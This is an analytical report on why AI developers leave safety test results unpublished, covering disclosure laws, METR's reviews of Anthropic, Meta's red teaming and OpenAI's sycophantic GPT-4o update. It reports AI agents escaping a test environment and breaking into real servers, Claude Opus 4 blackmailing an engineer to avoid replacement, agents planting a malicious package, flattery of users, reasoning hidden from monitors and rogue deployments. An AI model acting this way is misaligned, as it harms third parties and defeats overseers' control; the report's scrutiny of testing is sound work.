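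Few papers cover mental health, but system cards regularly include results on it. Strauss and colleagues counted only six company papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. *Brainrot* found 10 papers on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 AI papers from 2025. But Anthropic reported tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating in its June 2026 system card and again in September.

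OpenAI tests its models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with software that plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The conversation changes with the model's answers, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI describes this method as more rigorous than its earlier one, which used fixed conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on all three topics.

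So it would be wrong to conclude from the papers that the companies ignore the subject. But these tests measure whether a model's replies follow company policy, not whether people who talk to a chatbot every day for a year become lonelier or more dependent on it. Measuring that would take a study of actual users, and the shortage of papers may well reflect a real shortage of such research.

Human feedback is an example of the reverse. It was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' study, with 31 of the 80 papers, yet none of the headings in Anthropic's September 2026 card is about feedback methods. The card's introduction has only one sentence on all the training that turns the raw model into an assistant. Research on human feedback is mostly about how to train a model, so test scores reflect it only indirectly. Some of it may not have been used in any product. For example, Delaney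 and colleagues considered debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue while a person judges, too early in its development to help with the systems of the time. A paper on a safety technique is therefore not evidence that the company used the technique on a model it sells.

Interpretability falls between these two cases. It is the most common topic at the conferences, and the same card has a section on the model's internal workings, about four pages out of more than 200.

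A gap in older papers may also be weak evidence about current testing. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety published up to July 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI published results from a test in which an agent working on a browsing task comes across a simulated message board. The board contains instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI says it is still developing its tests in this area.

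Strauss and colleagues' data support the claim that companies publish few papers on the risks of deployed systems, but do not necessarily show that companies "severely neglect" those risks, as they conclude. Some testing draws on real use. OpenAI checks for hallucinations with ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and builds other safety tests from difficult cases in its traffic. Strauss and colleagues also say that companies keep detailed records of how their products behave and share very little of them, so companies may be doing a good deal of work privately.

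Outsiders can't learn from the tests in OpenAI's card how often ChatGPT misleads or harms the people who use it. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

A company with no relevant papers and no public plan may still have safety measures. Z.ai has no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list, and the institute found no public plan for how the company monitors AI systems that its own staff use. In the institute's survey, however, Z.ai reported that it has formal risk management for such use, covering risks such as scheming and hacking, and that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days. This is only the company's word, but without the survey, outsiders would have had no sign that these measures might exist.

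## Why a test that was run may go unpublished

Developers rarely explain why a result is missing from a system card, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from interviews, leaks to journalists, public disputes and the arguments companies make about disclosure rules. Some of these reasons justify leaving out a detail but not the whole test, and others explain why nobody ran the test.

### Hazards, spoiled tests and trade secrets

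Withholding a test is easiest to defend when publication would reveal hazardous content or risk spoiling the test for later models. Tests of safeguards raise a similar problem. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of a company's monitoring could help outside attackers, or help a model with unintended aims avoid detection.

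A sentence giving a test's name, date and rough outcome would seldom reveal anything dangerous, so danger is usually a poor explanation for omitting the test entirely. An exception is a result that would itself help attackers, such as finding that a certain kind of jailbreak still works on a model already on sale.

Trade secrecy can justify withholding more results. Rivals could learn from a benchmark score for an unannounced model that the model exists and roughly how good it is. In 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists in reporting that the company had introduced stricter vetting of research papers to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts that papers with "strategic"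 content had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its Transformer paper, which set out the design on which most current language models are based.

A six-month delay in publishing matters more for a safety test than in most sciences, because by the time the result comes out, a newer model may have replaced the one tested.

The scientists also described motives that had little to do with secrets. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports their claim that the company held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All this concerns research papers and comes from anonymous sources, so it is only indirect evidence about release tests.

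### Reputation and legal exposure

Google was reviewing papers for more than trade secrets well before then. In 2020 the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed that the company had added a round of checks for "sensitive topics". On a page for research staff, Google warned that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. One senior manager told researchers working on a study of content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A finding that passes this kind of review may still reach readers in a weaker form.

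OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a 2025 Wired investigation, which reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over the change. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, had left the year before, complaining that the many kinds of review made it hard to publish on important topics. These complaints concern economics and policy, and OpenAI may well treat its safety tests differently.

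Developers have good reason to expect bad publicity if they publish alarming test results, and they can avoid it by keeping quiet. In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4, working inside a fictional company, learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair. Alarming headlines followed, and critics on social media attacked Anthropic over another behaviour it had disclosed, the model's readiness to report its users to the authorities. Sharon Goldman suggested in Fortune that the backlash could make other companies less forthcoming.

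Reuel and colleagues scored release reports and found that the scores fell by half between 2022 and 2025. They also interviewed ten people about the reasons. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. All are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any worked for a frontier developer. One company employee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that bias got reasonable consideration but was not a priority, and that "given the current political climate" it was something "we downplay".

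Concern for reputation can also encourage testing. An academic told the interviewers that corporate customers focus on toxic output because they already treat it as a business risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. This fits the study's finding that developers report on sensitive content more consistently than on any other social impact.

There is less evidence about legal exposure. Regulators or plaintiffs can later use a published result against a company if its claims turn out to be misleading. Charnock and colleagues count that as a benefit of disclosure, but a company's lawyers may see it as a reason to say less. Reuel and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which would give developers some legal protection when they report problems in good faith. But none of the interviewees they quote describes a case in which lawyers stopped a publication.

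### Lack of time and weak methods

A team may also leave a result out because nobody has had time to check it and write it up. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. On that schedule, a test that finishes late or gives a puzzling result could easily be left out of the system card. One of Reuel and colleagues' non-profit interviewees complained of too few research staff for social impact work, and a company evaluator described designing new methods as "incredibly time consuming".

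Sometimes a test goes unpublished because the developer's staff don't trust the result. An academic interviewee said that bias depends so heavily on context that no real tests for it exist. Another interviewee said that environmental impact is hard to measure, partly because some providers of computing power won't reveal even the zip code of their data centre. Withholding an unreliable figure is reasonable, but a developer could still say that it tried to measure something and explain why it didn't trust the result.

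Reuel and colleagues attribute the steep fall in reporting on environmental costs to changed incentives, and the gaps on privacy and on data labellers' working conditions more to a lack of good methods. Weak methods can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, since measurement can hardly have become harder so suddenly.

Many of the interviewees' answers explain why tests were not run as well as why results were not published. One said that evaluations are often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. The interviewers could ask whether the organisation had run evaluations that it left out of its latest model card and, if so, why. None of the quotations in the paper's findings identifies such a test, so the interviews are better evidence of motives than of how often companies withhold results.

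Some results come out late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared about a year and a half after the model did. Readers can't tell from the delay whether OpenAI had the results all along or ran the tests later.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators often depend on a developer's staff to learn about unpublished testing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what staff may share with evaluators.

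In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact, and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, also worked on the investigation. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. The three published a four-page letter a week later, and OpenAI replied the next day (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

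OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it describes a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the details.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI opened a leak investigation after the news site The Information published a story on 1 September about a technique in GPT-6 Astra that made the model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face logs. A spokeswoman said that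 the company had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the researchers' dismissals.

The researchers deny ever having shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Each of the three gave a separate account:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
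|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was part of the job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised the conversation with Greenblatt, and Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and did not remove it on request. Wang opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

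Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired three safety researchers was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

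Outsiders cannot settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI's account is hard to check without details. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which makes that dismissal harder to understand. But employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes the company in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that it might have good reasons it can't easily share.

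The secrets in question mostly concerned model design, and neither side alleges that OpenAI suppressed a particular test result. The dispute still matters for testing because a model's design can determine how much of its reasoning evaluators can read. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, outside evaluators will probably learn less about unpublished tests, whatever the reasons for the dismissals. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

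### Why silence should reveal bad news

According to an argument from economics, none of these motives should keep bad results hidden for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose every developer has run a safety test scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), all scores are equally likely, and everyone knows the test took place. Developers can withhold their scores but can't lie about them.

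If all developers stayed silent about their results, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5. Any developer with a better result would then gain by publishing it. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones falls to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Outsiders can therefore infer from a developer's silence that its result was bad.

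Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if outsiders don't know whether a test exists. A developer with a bad result can then hide among those that have no result. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has run the test, and suppose that developers withhold every result below some threshold *t*. Outsiders who hear nothing have two possibilities to weigh:

- The developer ran no test. This has probability 1 − *p*, and the best guess about the model's safety is 0.5.
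- The developer ran the test and got a result below *t*. This has probability *p*·*t*, and the average of such results is *t*/2.

The outsiders' estimate is the weighted average of the two cases:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*·*t*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*·*t*]

A developer whose result is exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

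*p*·*t*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

and the solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that a test exists (*p*) | Developers withhold results below (*t*) | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers test, a developer with a result of 0.2 can stay silent, and outsiders will estimate 0.41. Most silent developers here have no result to hide, yet outsiders rate them below the 0.5 they deserve. As testing becomes more common, developers hide fewer of their results, but silence becomes more suspicious.

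Something close to Dye's condition arose in the weeks between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that it was unclear during that time whether Google had done any safety testing. The argument also applies to Grok 4. Once xAI's adviser had said that tests existed, readers who believed the adviser should have become more suspicious of xAI's silence, because having nothing to report could no longer explain it.

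Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI developers. In the model, the result is a single number that a company either publishes accurately or withholds. An AI developer has dozens of results and can publish a true but selective summary of them.

The model also assumes that the act of publishing takes nothing off a developer's payoff. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such a deduction is enough to keep some results hidden even when everyone knows the test exists. With the same 0-to-1 results and a deduction of 0.1, a developer whose result is at the threshold *t* gets *t* − 0.1 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. The two are equal at *t* = 0.2, so developers withhold everything below that. For a biology test that needs heavy redaction, the deduction could be much larger, and a developer might withhold even a fairly good result.

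Readers also don't all rank results in the same way. A high score on a hacking test may worry regulators but impress customers. And many readers won't notice that a test is missing, so a developer that leaves it out may lose much less than the model predicts.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that the model treats *p* as fixed, while a real developer decides whether to test. A developer that expects a bad result, and knows that outsiders will demand to see it, may prefer not to run the test. Requiring developers to run certain tests removes that option. Even requiring them to state which tests they ran, without the scores, would make silence about the results more informative.

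### What the law sends to the public and to officials

Recent laws create duties of this kind, but much of the information goes only to officials.

| | What the public gets | What only officials get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries, normally quarterly, of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents | Signed in September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 |
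| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework that also covers internal use | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and reports of safety incidents | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The framework and model reports themselves, and reports of serious incidents | Published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the underlying AI Act duties since 2 August 2026 |

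The two American laws' duties listed in the table apply to large developers. Under SB 53, a company must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

SB 53 lets a company redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It must also explain significant changes to its framework. The rule on redactions may be the law's most useful provision for outside readers, because they learn that material was removed.

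SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments, not a list of every test behind them, so a developer can leave out an awkward test without redacting anything. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tests for bias, environmental costs or emotional dependence on chatbots fall largely outside this definition.

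Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adding voluntary commitments on auditing. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

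An auditor who sees an unpublished test can inform the public only if the contract allows it. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, though both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence the month before. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether there were major redactions. One contract Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

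The companies fear that evaluators will reveal their secrets to rivals, which is a real risk when the same few organisations examine several developers. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access excludes model architectures, according to The Wall Street Journal.

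### Models in use inside the company

A system card normally accompanies a release, so it is poorly suited to reporting on models that a company uses internally for months before selling them, or never sells. A misaligned model used in research could distort safety findings, plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, and drew up a list of questions. The questions apply to any model whose work shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use that model.

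| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill, and the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models |
| Usage | The models' tasks, and how long they work without human direction |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how staff report incidents |

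If a developer can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Answering the last could be uncomfortable for a company whose models now write much of its code, but a single percentage would reveal little to a competitor.

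Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies already publish some information of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use.

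Outsiders would struggle to verify such reports without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their public frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use against them later. That is less reassuring for the confidential parts, which only a few officials or evaluators could compare with events. A duty to publish could also discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, in case they find something they would have to disclose. Confidential reporting reduces that risk, but the public must then rely on whoever reads the reports.

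## What unpublished records have shown

Outsiders can occasionally compare what a developer published with what it knew. Evaluators have read unredacted reports under confidentiality agreements, a New Mexico court has heard Meta's internal test results, and journalists have obtained spreadsheets from a Meta contractor's project. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published embarrassing records of their own.

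### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, METR checked Anthropic's arguments about risk against unpublished material. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model could take over research from people.

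| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field |
| What METR received | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, and an interview with one employee | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | The questions from a staff survey, details of how Anthropic followed it up, an internal review, and some results on whether AI was speeding up research |
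| Redactions | Small, and marked where they occur | Five passages, each with a footnote | None for METR to assess |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees, with doubts about several steps | Agrees, but not because of the evidence in the report |

For the first two reports, METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had weighed them fairly against the public's interest, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements. It judged the 2025 redactions justified on balance, agreeing that the material could help competitors or people planning misuse. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of some internal research.

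METR also found the five redactions of 2026 reasonable, with small reservations. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and should have labeled a passage withheld for "public safety" as "public safety and operational security".

METR's approval is useful because ordinary readers can't see what was redacted. But the redactions mattered less than information that Anthropic had never put in the report. Readers couldn't tell from the report that this information was missing, and METR learned of it by asking questions.

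One example concerns SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

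Another exchange was about Anthropic's scan of its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying, which substantially reduced METR's concern. The published report could have included both facts in one sentence.

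The 2025 review led to a more serious correction. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company knew of no reason the test results would be especially misleading. Several were about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for certain reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down, which would falsely reassure anyone who reads the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions.

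Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The first answer was wrong because Anthropic had not looked closely enough at its own training, which can happen without anyone hiding anything. The error might have gone uncorrected if METR had accepted that answer.

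METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, which is mildly reassuring.

### A survey of sixteen employees

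The May 2026 review gives the clearest example of how a summary can differ from the record behind it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of its tests for this were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

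Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to its system card for Opus 4.6, three people had at first said such a replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted them, and said that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

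METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no", reasoning that the original answer was clearly about something else. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that one participant didn't directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

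The "below 50%" answer is the larger problem. It was the lowest option on the form, so Anthropic's summary would have been the same if all fifteen respondents had put the chance at 40%. A 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months would hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also saw how Anthropic had worded the survey. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter treatment under the company's safety policy, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards low estimates. The follow-up might have the same effect, since Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR read summaries of those conversations and found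 no sign of strong pressure.

Some of the unpublished evidence supported Anthropic's case. The company gave METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, results on a general index of capabilities, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful but insufficient evidence of lower risk. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

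Anthropic's February case included neither source of reassurance. Its conclusion was probably correct, but the report gave readers poor grounds for believing it. METR wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the count and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the question.

### Four companies open their internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It covered AI agents used inside the companies, whether or not their models were publicly available. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

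Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and supervised them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

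No participant had a right to approve the final text, whereas Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews of the company. The companies got a courtesy copy a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR is unusually frank about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce the departure. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell from the list alone whether others started. The option to leave may have made companies more willing to join, but it also would have allowed a company with alarming information in its private report to withdraw without the public knowing.

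Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR promised to flag a removal only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the report notes every such redaction, but that the companies also removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. This guarantee is weaker than in the Anthropic reviews, where readers could see the location of every redaction.

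METR itself sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships with the companies. METR also accepts free model access and computing credits from companies, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

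METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and its openness about the process is a reason to take them seriously. The report is best read as a set of facts that four companies were willing to have published, together with a judgement by people who had seen more than was published. It is poor evidence of which company tests best, because METR deliberately avoided that question.

### Meta's results in court

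In February 2026, a court heard figures from Meta's internal red teaming of a chatbot product, disclosed without the company's permission in New Mexico's lawsuit over the safety of children on its platforms. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) gives the failure rates as 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category covering sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm.

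Meta replied that it never launched the product, because of these results. If so, the testing worked as intended. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, an NYU notice about its professor Damon McCoy, an expert witness in the case, says that Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. It does not mention that the product was unreleased, so a parent who read only the notice might conclude that children were already using it.

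The rates measure how often the product failed on prompts that red teamers wrote to make it fail, so they do not estimate how often an ordinary teenager would have seen a harmful answer. The number of prompts matters less when failure rates are this high than when there are no failures. If the product had failed on 20 of only 30 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 83%, and even 47% would be alarming.

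A company that cancels a product because of its test results normally won't publish a system card for it, so the tests that had the greatest effect may be the least likely to appear in print. The published record then understates the effect of testing. It also leaves out how dangerous a product can be when a company is deciding whether to sell it, and which results are bad enough to stop a launch.

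Meta had reason to regret having the figures in writing. According to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026), a jury found in March that the company had made false or misleading statements and engaged in unconscionable trade practices. The penalty was $375 million. The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health. The verdict covered much more than an unreleased chatbot, but it will probably make lawyers more cautious about internal test results.

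### Meta's tests of other companies' chatbots

Meta also tested its rivals' chatbots. In the summer of 2026, WIRED reported on a project known internally as Cannes, in which hundreds of contractors used accounts with false birth dates to pose as under-18s and send prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. The contractors copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, completed in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the work was still going on in April 2026. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) summarises WIRED's findings.

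One spreadsheet WIRED saw had 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in crisis. Some contractors found the work alarming and feared they were generating or preserving abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED said the content did not qualify as abuse material.

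Meta confirmed the work, called it responsible and standard in the industry, and said it did not train its own models on competitors' answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, disagreed that a long project with fake children's accounts was standard, and warned that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices. All three targets prohibit such testing in their terms of service. Character.AI said that Meta had broken its terms. Google said it did not have enough information to judge, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* (2026).

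WIRED's documents don't show what Meta did with the answers. It may have used them to set a standard for its own products, or only to find out how far behind or ahead it was. Either way, the companies that could have fixed the faults didn't know for months that a large body of safety results on three of the most popular chatbots existed. In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, both companies consented to the tests and published results.

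A count of system cards would miss this project entirely, because a developer's unpublished testing can extend well beyond the models it sells.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o is the clearest example of a developer explaining which tests it ran, which it did not, and how it weighed them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

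OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The fuller account that followed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers all the checks before launch. In a blog entry with the same title, Willison (2025) praises the fuller account, comparing it to a good engineering report after an outage, and recalls having criticised the first as "relatively thin".

| Check | What OpenAI found before launch |
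|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the model felt slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |
| Research on emotional reliance and related issues | Under way, but not yet part of the launch process |

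OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease about an update should outweigh good scores and happy users. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It also suspected that users' approval had contributed to the problem, because the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate a model higher when it agrees with them.

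OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy during the launch process, so it had no result to withhold, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. But it had received a warning in expert testers' remarks, and it had reported neither the warning nor the lack of a test.

OpenAI wrote system cards only for big launches. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It expected this update to be subtle, so it did not announce the change proactively. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, and an update to the default model could matter more to them than the release of a specialised new one. OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of such updates in future.

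The account also shows that the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. A reader who saw only the scores in a system card might assume that a bad result on either kind of test would delay a release. OpenAI said that it would now treat faults such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, and would add tests for sycophancy.

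### Evaluations that reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests for similar incidents and found some it had not known about. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

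In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it had identified the target as real.

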